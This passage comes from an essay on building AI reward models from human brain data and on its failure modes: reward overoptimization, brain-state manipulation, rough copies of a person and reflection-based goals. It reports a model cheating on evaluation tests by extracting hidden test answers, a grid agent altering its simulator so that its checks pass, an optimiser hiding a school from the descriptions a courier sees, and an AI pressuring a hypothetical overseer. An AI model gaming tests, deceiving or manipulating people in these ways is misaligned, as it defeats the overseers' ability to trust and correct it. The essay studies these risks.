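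### Rare, enormous errors

A reward model's largest errors can matter more than its average error. Suppose it scores one plan in a million 1,000 points too high, and a new policy picks that plan 1% of the time. The policy's average score rises by 10 points. Because it behaves as before the other 99% of the time, its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.08. Choosing the better of two random plans from the starting policy gives a KL divergence of about 0.19. A KL limit loose enough to allow even this mild form of useful selection would therefore also allow the policy to exploit the error.

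If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, only one plan in a million would have an error above about 4.8 points. Picking such a plan 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.05 points, so the policy would do better by choosing generally good plans.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed (the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve), a policy can reach any score, however high, while doing no more real good than the starting policy and with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. If the errors and the true value are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit, loosening the limit on KL divergence makes the true value rise without bound.

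Kwa and colleagues also tested two existing reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found strings so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. These results are reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors in practice are unrelated to true value, and they warn that future reward models could have heavier tails.

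A reward model built from brain recordings would need its own test. Neurons can fire only so fast, but a network that predicts their firing has no upper limit unless its builders add one. Capping the score for each outcome prevents runaway scores. With a cap of 20 points, the one-in-a-million plan could raise the average by at most 0.2 if ordinary plans score above zero. But the cap also stops the optimiser from telling very good plans from even better ones.

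### Changing the brain instead of the world

These failures could also affect a reward model trained on typed answers. Scores based on brain responses can fail in another way, because an optimiser can raise them without improving anything the person cares about. It could raise the courier's score by finding a better road, but also by playing music in the cab, recommending a drug or showing the courier a picture designed to activate the right neurons.

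Researchers can already design such pictures for the visual system. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, used a neural network to create images that pushed activity in area V4 of monkeys' visual cortex beyond naturally occurring levels. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* describes their method. For each recording site, they built a model that predicted its activity from the internal activity of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Then they generated images that the model predicted would produce high activity. The recordings came from three monkeys, and the natural images they were shown were 640 grey pictures of things like animals, boats and chairs.

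The results were imperfect, but the method could control sites separately even when they responded to overlapping parts of the visual field. Similar methods work on people. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images or synthetically generated images* averaged models of eight people's brains, then used the average to pick 40 photographs out of 72,000 for each of three brain regions. It also generated new images. The measured responses matched the intended ones well.

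Vision is very different from preference, and attempts to model emotional regions are at an early stage. Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, modelled the amygdala, which is involved in emotion and motivation, using fMRI from 20 people who watched a romantic comedy. They generated images that strongly activated the models, but didn't show them to anyone. The models' predictions had a correlation of only about 0.05 with real amygdala activity, compared with 0.22 for early visual areas, so images that strongly activate the models may have no effect on a real amygdala.

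In an MIT press release republished by Medical Xpress (2019), Bashivan suggested that researchers could use a good model of the neurons involved in emotion to drive those neurons in ways that relieve disorders such as depression. An optimiser rewarded for the courier's brain response could use the same model to make the courier content with anything.

This is a problem for the 2023 post's plan to rely on better networks and more data. A more accurate model of the brain would be less likely to give high scores to plans that don't appeal to the real courier. But it would also be a better tool for designing inputs that affect him or her. Bashivan and colleagues expect more accurate models to give more accurate control. Even a perfect model of brain responses would give the picture in the cab a high score.

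An optimiser that can control what the courier believes doesn't need strange pictures. Brains respond to what people believe, whether or not it is true. The courier would feel the same relief whether the van avoided the school or the dashboard falsely reported that it had. On the courier's scoring rule, where low scores are best, the ten-minute route past the school scores 20 and the quiet route scores 13. If an optimiser writes the descriptions that the courier reacts to, it can leave out the school. The school route then appears to score 10, and the van takes it. The nurse who works nights would fare even worse, because the courier would never discover the mistake.

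### Systems that exploit their own tests

In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that were. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since found many cases of exploitation that appeared deliberate, though the systems were exploiting software tests rather than a learned reward model.

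In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR defined cheating as any attempt to exploit bugs in the test environment or use a strategy that the task disallowed. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

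The cheating made the test results almost useless. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
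| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures reliable. Someone who saw only the raw scores would have put the model's time horizon at more than twenty times the estimate from METR's usual method. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication but had little reason to exaggerate a finding like this. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat, so the rate isn't a fixed property of GPT-5.6 Sol.

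A software task has rules that someone can write down, and METR could read the model's reasoning to look for violations. A reward model drawn from the courier's brain would have no written rules to check against. METR also warns that if future models show much less bad behaviour, they may have learned to evade detection. Researchers who used visible cheating as their signal to stop optimising might then stop too late.

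### Scoring outcomes instead of brain states

The most direct protection against manipulating the brain is to score what happens in the world. Researchers could still train the reward model on the courier's brain responses, but the finished model would score a predicted outcome, including anything done to the courier, instead of the courier's later brain state. A plan to drive past the school while distracting the courier with a picture would then get the score the courier would give the whole plan beforehand, which is presumably low. Kosoy's restriction to the user's past has a similar aim.

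This also helps with false beliefs, if the predictions are accurate. An optimiser that can influence the prediction can omit the school from it, instead of from the dashboard. The part of the system that predicts outcomes should therefore be trained only for accuracy, and not rewarded when a plan scores well. Researchers would also have to show the courier accurate and fairly complete descriptions during training, or the model would learn to score misleading ones.

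Scoring outcomes doesn't solve the hospice problem, because a model that never learned to give hospices any weight will give them none even when the prediction is accurate. The theorem by Marklund and colleagues covers this kind of objective. In their example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The reduction is real, but a catastrophic blackout eventually follows.

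### Uncertainty, restraint and asking

Uncertainty estimates can catch some of what the reward model has missed. Researchers might train three reward models on the same recordings and get penalties of 2, 6 and 10 points for passing a school. With the average penalty of 6, the new five-minute road past the school scores 11, so the van takes it instead of the quiet route, which scores 13. A pessimistic optimiser would use the highest penalty, 10. The road would then score 15, and the van would stay on the quiet route.

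Pessimism, like averaging over several networks, can't help with something that every model leaves out, such as the hospice. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, whose work Aouad and colleagues cite, using several reward models reduces the exploitation of errors but doesn't eliminate it. A very pessimistic optimiser would also avoid most new roads, including the good ones, because the models' predictions will tend to differ about anything new.

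Limiting the optimiser avoids the part of the curve where the true reward falls. With the invented values of α and β, stopping at d = 3 gives a true reward of 2.1 out of a possible 2.5, well before the decline. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a very poor score can be useful to an agent whose capabilities are limited enough. But nobody can see the true reward, so researchers would have to estimate where it peaks by asking the courier to judge samples of the optimiser's plans.

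The usual way to limit optimisation is to penalise KL divergence from the starting policy. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked much like stopping early and didn't measurably improve the true reward at any given KL distance. It also fails when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. And a small change in behaviour, such as one wrong turn at a junction, can have a large effect. Kwa and colleagues mention a proposal to limit changes in the situations a policy reaches instead of changes in its actions. That deals with the wrong turn, but they say it has the same weakness against heavy-tailed errors.

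Limits are hardest to accept where a powerful optimiser would be most useful. People would build one to find plans the courier would never have thought of, and a limit rules out those plans.

Fresh recordings allow the optimiser to go further, because researchers can use them to retrain the reward model on the plans the optimiser has started to produce. On the invented curve, travelling a distance of 10 in one round gives no gain. Two rounds of 5, with the reward model retrained in between, would give a gain of 2.5 each. Gao and colleagues do a similar calculation for reinforcement learning, in which the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Their calculation assumes that every round goes as well as the first and that the distances add up, which they haven't tested.

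In each round, the courier would spend more hours in the scanner looking at the strangest plans so far. A hospice would probably come up in a session before the van had passed it many times. But new recordings can't correct a false belief that the courier still holds. They also come from someone the AI has already influenced, so using them undermines Kosoy's restriction to the past. Researchers could reduce this problem by recording people who had never used the system, but they would learn less about the courier.

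Deferring to the person helps most when the AI system can recognise gaps in its knowledge. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep learning preferences as it works, by asking about outcomes it is unsure of and accepting feedback on its actions. They leave open the question of when this would prevent a catastrophe.

The value of a question is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the AI estimates that the courier's penalty for passing the school is equally likely to be 2 or 10 points. The new road has an expected score of 11, so the AI would take it without asking. If it asks, it can take the new road for a score of 7 if the penalty is 2, or the quiet route for 13 if the penalty is 10. The average is 10, one point lower than without asking, so asking is worthwhile if it takes the courier less than a minute.

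The courier's answer depends on the information that comes with the question, so an AI system rewarded for approval would have a reason to describe the road misleadingly. And if the AI were wrongly certain that the penalty is 2 points, it would calculate that asking is worth nothing and drive past the school. A fixed rule could require it to ask before using any road that wasn't in the recordings, however confident it was. But the courier would then have to answer many unnecessary questions, and somebody would have to decide what counts as the equivalent of a new road when the plan concerns a hospital or a law.

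## Is there anything between a whole mind and a model of preferences?

Some proposals fall between an upload and a reward model. They copy only part of what produces a person's judgements, such as the drives the person was born with.

| What to copy | What it leaves out | What researchers would need |
|---|---|---|
| The inborn drives that a person's values grew from | Everything the person has learned | A map of how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce those drives |
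| A network that imitates the person's behaviour and brain activity | Cells, synapses and brain chemistry | Long recordings of the person acting and thinking |
| The conclusions the person would reach after very long reflection | Any running copy of the person | Enough brain data to define the person mathematically |

### Inborn drives

According to Byrnes, the brain has a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It does little useful at birth, but gradually builds a model of the world and learns to plan. The steering part, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that evolution fixed. It trains the learning part with signals such as pain and the pleasure of eating when hungry. Together, these signals make up the innate reward function. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that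 every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from this function.

Concepts such as "school" and "colleague" are not built into the steering part, because people learn them after birth. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict the steering part's signals from what the person is thinking about. In the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone uses laughter as an example. The steering part triggers laughter when it detects slight danger but no serious threat, as when somebody tickles a baby. A Thought Assessor that learns to predict this reaction can extend it to more and more abstract kinds of slight danger, such as an awkward remark at dinner.

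Marblestone wants neuroscientists to map the steering part. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have hardly explored training signals, and that they can still learn about those from the brain. A mapping project might compare the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts to find which signals make an animal friendly. Mineault and colleagues similarly propose in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) to infer the brain's loss functions, the quantities that its learning reduces. If future AI systems learn as brains do, their programmers will have to write a reward function. Byrnes says nobody knows how to write one that would make such a system care whether people live or die.

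The drives are also a much smaller target than a whole brain. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes estimates that the brain's algorithms have at most hundreds to low thousands of distinct functional parts. People have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and those genes also build the rest of the body.

Some evidence supports the division. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That makes sense if detailed rules evolved in those regions while the cortex evolved to learn. Catherine Dulac's laboratory has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact afterwards.

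Explaining loneliness in mice is far from explaining why people care about justice. Byrnes argues that learning and planning alone can't produce good motives. If programmers set every reward in MuZero, a game-playing program, to zero, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. This shows that a learner needs some reward, but it doesn't show that all of the brain's inborn guidance comes from the steering part. Byrnes acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists would probably reject his claim that the cortex learns from scratch. If they are right, a map of the steering part would miss some of what evolution contributed.

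The main objection is that the same drives can produce different values in adults. Suppose the steering part sends an alarm signal of 20 whenever someone nearly gets hurt, and 0 otherwise. After each trip past a school, a Thought Assessor moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards the signal it received. A first near miss raises the prediction from 0 to 2, and another on the next trip raises it to 3.8. Over many trips, the prediction stays close to the average signal, which is 10 for a courier who saw a near miss on half of those trips and 2 for one who saw them on a tenth.

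If the predictions become the couriers' penalties, the first courier takes the quiet route and the second goes past the school. Their drives are identical, so a perfect copy of the drives can't show which route either courier wants.

Songbirds are a real example. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times, while dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the memory. The drive amounts to "match your tutor", so it doesn't specify a particular song. The signal corrects the bird strongly when it practises alone, but the same circuits suppress the signal when the bird sings to a mate. Researchers who inferred the loss function only from practice sessions would therefore be wrong about courtship.

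The drives might also fail if copied into a different kind of learner. *Brain-inspired LLM alignment* suggests that crude inborn signals work for most people only because the part of the brain that learns evolved alongside them and tends to generalise from them in the right way. An artificial network given the same alarm signal might learn to look away from the road while driving, because near misses it didn't see wouldn't set off the alarm.

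Byrnes can reply that he isn't trying to reproduce the courier. He asks about the training environment as well as the reward function, and developers could control an AI system's training much more closely than parents control a child's upbringing. He hopes for a system that isn't indifferent to people, whatever its preferences about side roads. This is a good answer, but it changes the aim, because a system with kind drives would still have to find out what the courier wants, as a well-meaning stranger would.

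To keep what the courier has learned, researchers could copy the adult Thought Assessors instead. This would fit Sotala's definition of values, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, which is its learned prediction of future reward. But a Thought Assessor only connects learned concepts to a prediction, so researchers would have to copy the concepts as well, which would bring the copy closer to an upload.

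The approach also depends on what kind of AI people build. Byrnes doesn't expect large language models to reach general intelligence, and Marblestone grants that if they do, the theory has little bearing on AI safety. *Brain-inspired LLM alignment* sketches a compromise in which extra outputs on a language model act as Thought Assessors. Each would score a candidate thought on one quality, such as honesty, and a human-written formula would combine the scores. The system would keep the best of several thoughts at each step.

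This uses the brain's arrangement but none of its drives, so people would still have to decide what counts and how much weight to give it. It would also involve a lot of optimisation. Choosing the best of ten thoughts adds about 1.4 units of KL divergence, and doing so a hundred times in a row adds 140. Choosing the best of 60,000 complete answers, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, adds only 10.

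Even Marblestone thinks testing the theory would take several very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. He also warns that a full understanding of how drives steer people might not carry over to a superintelligent system.

### A rough copy of a person

Low-fidelity imitation would keep what a person has learned and leave out the biology behind it. At a workshop on whole brain emulation, a group that included Gwern worked on a version they called "Lo-Fi Uploading". One member described it in a comment under *8 examples*, Byrnes's case against emulation without understanding. The commenter agreed that modelling every kind of neuron would be enormously complex, and concluded that researchers should skip it. Records of a system's behaviour in many situations contain indirect information about how it works, so a network trained on enough of them can recover some of the system's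 structure. Developers already do something like this, called distillation, when they train one network to reproduce another's outputs.

The group would start with a mouse, filling a laboratory with cameras and sensors, including some on the animals. They would then build a detailed simulation of the laboratory, containing a simulated mouse body controlled by a network. The simulation would let a program calculate how each small change to the network would change the body's movements. They would train the network until the simulated mouse behaved like the real one, then train a second network to predict the first network's parameters from a brain scan.

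If that last step worked for people, a scan alone could produce a copy, without years of filming. But each mouse provides only one example of a scan matched with a trained copy, so the second network would need a great many mice. A human version would need a great many volunteers, each of whom would still have to be recorded for long enough to train a copy.

Mitelut's *A theory of neural emulators* (2024) relies more on brain recordings. His emulators are networks that predict an animal's brain activity and behaviour together, from earlier recordings of both. He calculates that recording 15 rodents continuously for two years, with 1,000 readings a second from each of 128 sites, would provide on the order of 100 trillion tokens, about as many as he estimates went into GPT-4. One person recorded in the same way would provide about 8 trillion, far more than the 140 billion that the 2023 post's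 network needs, but would have to live with implanted electrodes for two years.

Mitelut conjectures that a sufficiently accurate emulator would reproduce an animal's behaviour and even its conscious states, although nobody could explain how. Part of his evidence is that electrical stimulation during awake brain surgery can give patients emotions, images or an urge to act, so these states can occur without their usual causes. This is weak support for the conjecture, because the electrode replaces only the trigger, and the rest of the brain still has to produce the state.

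*Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes training a network from scratch to predict one person's actions, with that person's brain data as an extra input. The plan is partly a response to a warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, that an alien actress who can predict what you will do must be smarter than you. Training scores a network on the probability it gives to each action, but a simulation of the person, run once, produces only one action. If the person does something 1% of the time, estimating that probability to within about a tenth of its value takes roughly 10,000 runs. Training may therefore favour a network that reasons about the person from outside instead of simulating them, and that network could be cleverer than the person and act quite differently in a new situation.

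Brain data might remove the need for this cleverness. If the recordings almost determine the next action, a single run of a simulation is also a good prediction. Very recent recordings would make prediction too easy, because a signal from just before the courier turns the wheel may show only that the arms are about to move. The plan is therefore to supply older and older recordings as training continues. Older recordings determine the action less fully, which brings back some of the original problem. The plan therefore works only if the network has settled into simulating the person by then.

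The network also mustn't need to predict anything apart from the person. To predict the courier's half of a phone call, for example, it would have to predict the dispatcher's half too, unless the researchers supplied every word of it. According to a note added to the essay, this is the biggest obstacle, and training would need a very carefully constructed environment. A commenter also doubted that such a network would generalise properly, since machine-learning researchers have struggled with distribution shift for years. The essay's author replied that generalisation is improving quickly in practice and that theorists are starting to understand it.

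### Testing a copy's values

Another commenter on *8 examples* doubted that anyone could verify a high-level copy, because it might imitate a person for a good while without thinking the way that person does.

To test a copy of the courier, researchers would have to compare how often the courier and the copy pick each route. Checking whether they make the same choice each time would often fail even a perfect copy, because the courier isn't consistent. The courier picks the quiet route over the school route 13 times in 14, so a perfect copy that chose independently would disagree with the courier about 13% of the time. Comparing frequencies takes a lot of data. If the copy's penalty for passing the school were 9 points instead of 10, it would choose the quiet route 90% of the time instead of 93%, and researchers would need about 1,500 choices from each to have a good chance of noticing the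 difference.

Large errors would show up sooner, but only on questions that somebody thought to ask. If the courier and the copy agreed on all of 3,000 clear-cut questions, researchers could be 95% confident that they would disagree on no more than about one in 1,000 similar ones. A copy that made a million such decisions could still get a thousand wrong. The result also wouldn't guarantee agreement on new kinds of questions, such as the first one about a hospice.

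Supporters of rough copies can reply that an upload would need behavioural tests too, even though its wiring would come from the person's brain. Since Mitelut's emulators predict brain activity as well as actions, researchers could also check whether the copy's predicted brain response to a hospice matches the courier's recorded one. This might expose a copy that reached the right answer for the wrong reason. The test would be imperfect, because a network can improve at predicting brain signals while getting worse at other tasks, as happened in *LaBraM at Scale*.

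Short predictions are much easier to check. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests, in its author's reply to a comment, running an emulation for twenty seconds to warn a person before they take a reasoning step they will soon regret. The person could find out almost immediately whether the emulation was right, if the researchers sometimes withheld the warning.

A copy that did alignment research for a year would be harder to check, because even a perfect copy would change. The essay's author expects an emulation to drift from the original unless it keeps studying her. One commenter thought a fast copy would diverge quickly, since their own values had changed over ten years at normal speed. The author answered that people usually endorse the way their values change. The commenter objected that people judge the change by the values they ended up with.

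### What a person would conclude after long thought

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, makes the end of a long process of reflection the goal. Paul Christiano is an alignment researcher, and indirect normativity is an approach that describes an AI system's values without listing them. For example, the description might refer to what a rational agent would value in ideal conditions, according to EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea as a utility function, which can be written as

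U(w) = how good a person would judge world w to be after ideal reflection

Christiano's version starts with brain data from a real person and defines a mathematical model of them that explains the data. It then defines an imaginary situation in which this person has a computer with no limits on speed or memory. The person can use it to build a pleasant place to live, create companions, study for as long as necessary, and work out what the AI is doing in the real world. In the end they output a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

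The AI only has to reason about how this calculation would turn out, and nobody ever runs it. Mathematicians often reason this way. The number 7 to the power of a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) has far too many digits to write down, but it must end in 1, because the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat every four steps. Similarly, an AI might conclude that torturing people would lower its number, because nearly anyone who thought about it would object.

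Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he didn't consider it an adequate solution. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, which introduced the idea to LessWrong, he argued that it made sense, with catastrophe threatening, to delegate the philosophical work to someone with more time.

A commenter, apparently the cryptographer Wei Dai, objected that the AI might influence the hypothetical person even though it can't send them a message. If the person predicts the AI accurately, the prediction will include whatever the AI decides to do. The AI could therefore adopt a plan that, once predicted, would persuade or threaten the person into setting a goal that is easy to achieve. The commenter at first thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

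Another commenter replied that the hypothetical person shouldn't take input from the AI or simulate it, just as they shouldn't run any other dangerous AI. The objector called this a good point. But Christiano expected the person to take input from the AI eventually, once the person was powerful enough, because that is how they would control it. Someone who never looked at the AI could still write a general rule for scoring worlds, but couldn't check what the AI did with the rule.

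Another objection is that the AI might not understand its own goal. A definition could contain only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, which is a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. It would still specify the same person, but an AI that couldn't break the code would learn nothing from it about what that person thinks of torture. Christiano's definition includes the data, but early on, an AI might find turning scans into a usable model of a person almost as hard as breaking the hash. He suggested that it could rely on people's understanding of one another, or ask them. Language models have since made this less worrying for easy cases, as they can predict what most people think of torture without any scan, but that doesn't show they could predict what one person would conclude after a thousand years.

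In later comments, Christiano described this difficulty as a basic concern about the 2012 definition. He also worried that hypothetical people living in such strange conditions might reach bad conclusions. He had noticed the problem early on, remarking that discovering he was in a hypothetical situation would change his views about the moral importance of hypothetical people.

Christiano's newer version refers to people who live in the real world, under an AI's protection, and who pass the question on to later people much like themselves. This should be easier to predict, but the later people might realise that something in their past was a mistake and keep quiet about it, because they wouldn't exist if it hadn't happened. Christiano said it wasn't clear how to handle this.

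*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* raises the more basic objection that Christiano's plan leaves all the hard work to simulated people. It proposes instead to identify the human decision procedure through neuroscience, improve it by its own standards, and give the result to an AI. This is close to what Ku's program attempts, and it would give researchers something they could inspect before switching on the AI. But they would first have to do the philosophy that Christiano hoped to delegate.

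### Preferences that would change

A reward model drawn from brain recordings captures only what someone wanted when the recordings were made. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues against giving an AI fixed human values, because people have revised theirs in response to new evidence and ideas. How much this objection matters depends on the kind of revision.

Some apparent changes in preference are only changes in belief. If the courier learns that the school is empty after four o'clock, they will happily drive past it in the evening. A snapshot of the courier's preferences can account for this if it scores the danger to children, but if it scores the road itself, it will keep the van on the slow route even when the school is empty.

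New concerns are harder to deal with. Suppose the courier talks to the nurse who works nights, then starts avoiding the road under the nurse's window. Perhaps the courier always cared about tired people but had never connected that concern with driving. A detailed snapshot might contain the general concern, and a capable AI could apply it to the road. But if the conversation created the concern, no earlier recording would contain it. An AI could account for it only by predicting how the courier would respond to the nurse, which requires some model of how the courier thinks.

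Reflection may not have a single outcome either. A courier who first hears about an injured child might settle on a penalty of 10 points for passing the school. If they first hear about a patient waiting for medicine, they might settle on 4. The van stays on the quiet route with a penalty of 10, but takes the new five-minute road past the school with a penalty of 4. One commenter on Christiano's proposal similarly worried that the hypothetical person's early decisions about how to live would affect all the later ones. Averaging over many possible courses of reflection, as Ku's program does, would give an answer, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

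A snapshot of preferences is good enough for deliveries, because people can replace it when it goes out of date. If the van is following last year's preferences, the courier can say so after a few bad journeys. But a plan that changed a country's laws, or how its children grow up, might leave nobody in a position to object.

Christiano's newer version suggests a way to avoid settling everything at the start, because the AI protects people and gathers resources for them while they do the reflecting themselves. At first, the AI would mainly need to know that people want to stay alive, keep their options open and think without interference, and it wouldn't need to know anyone's final values. Freedom from interference would be hard to score, because any AI that answers the courier's questions will affect what the courier concludes. Its reward model would have to distinguish a helpful explanation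 from a manipulative one.
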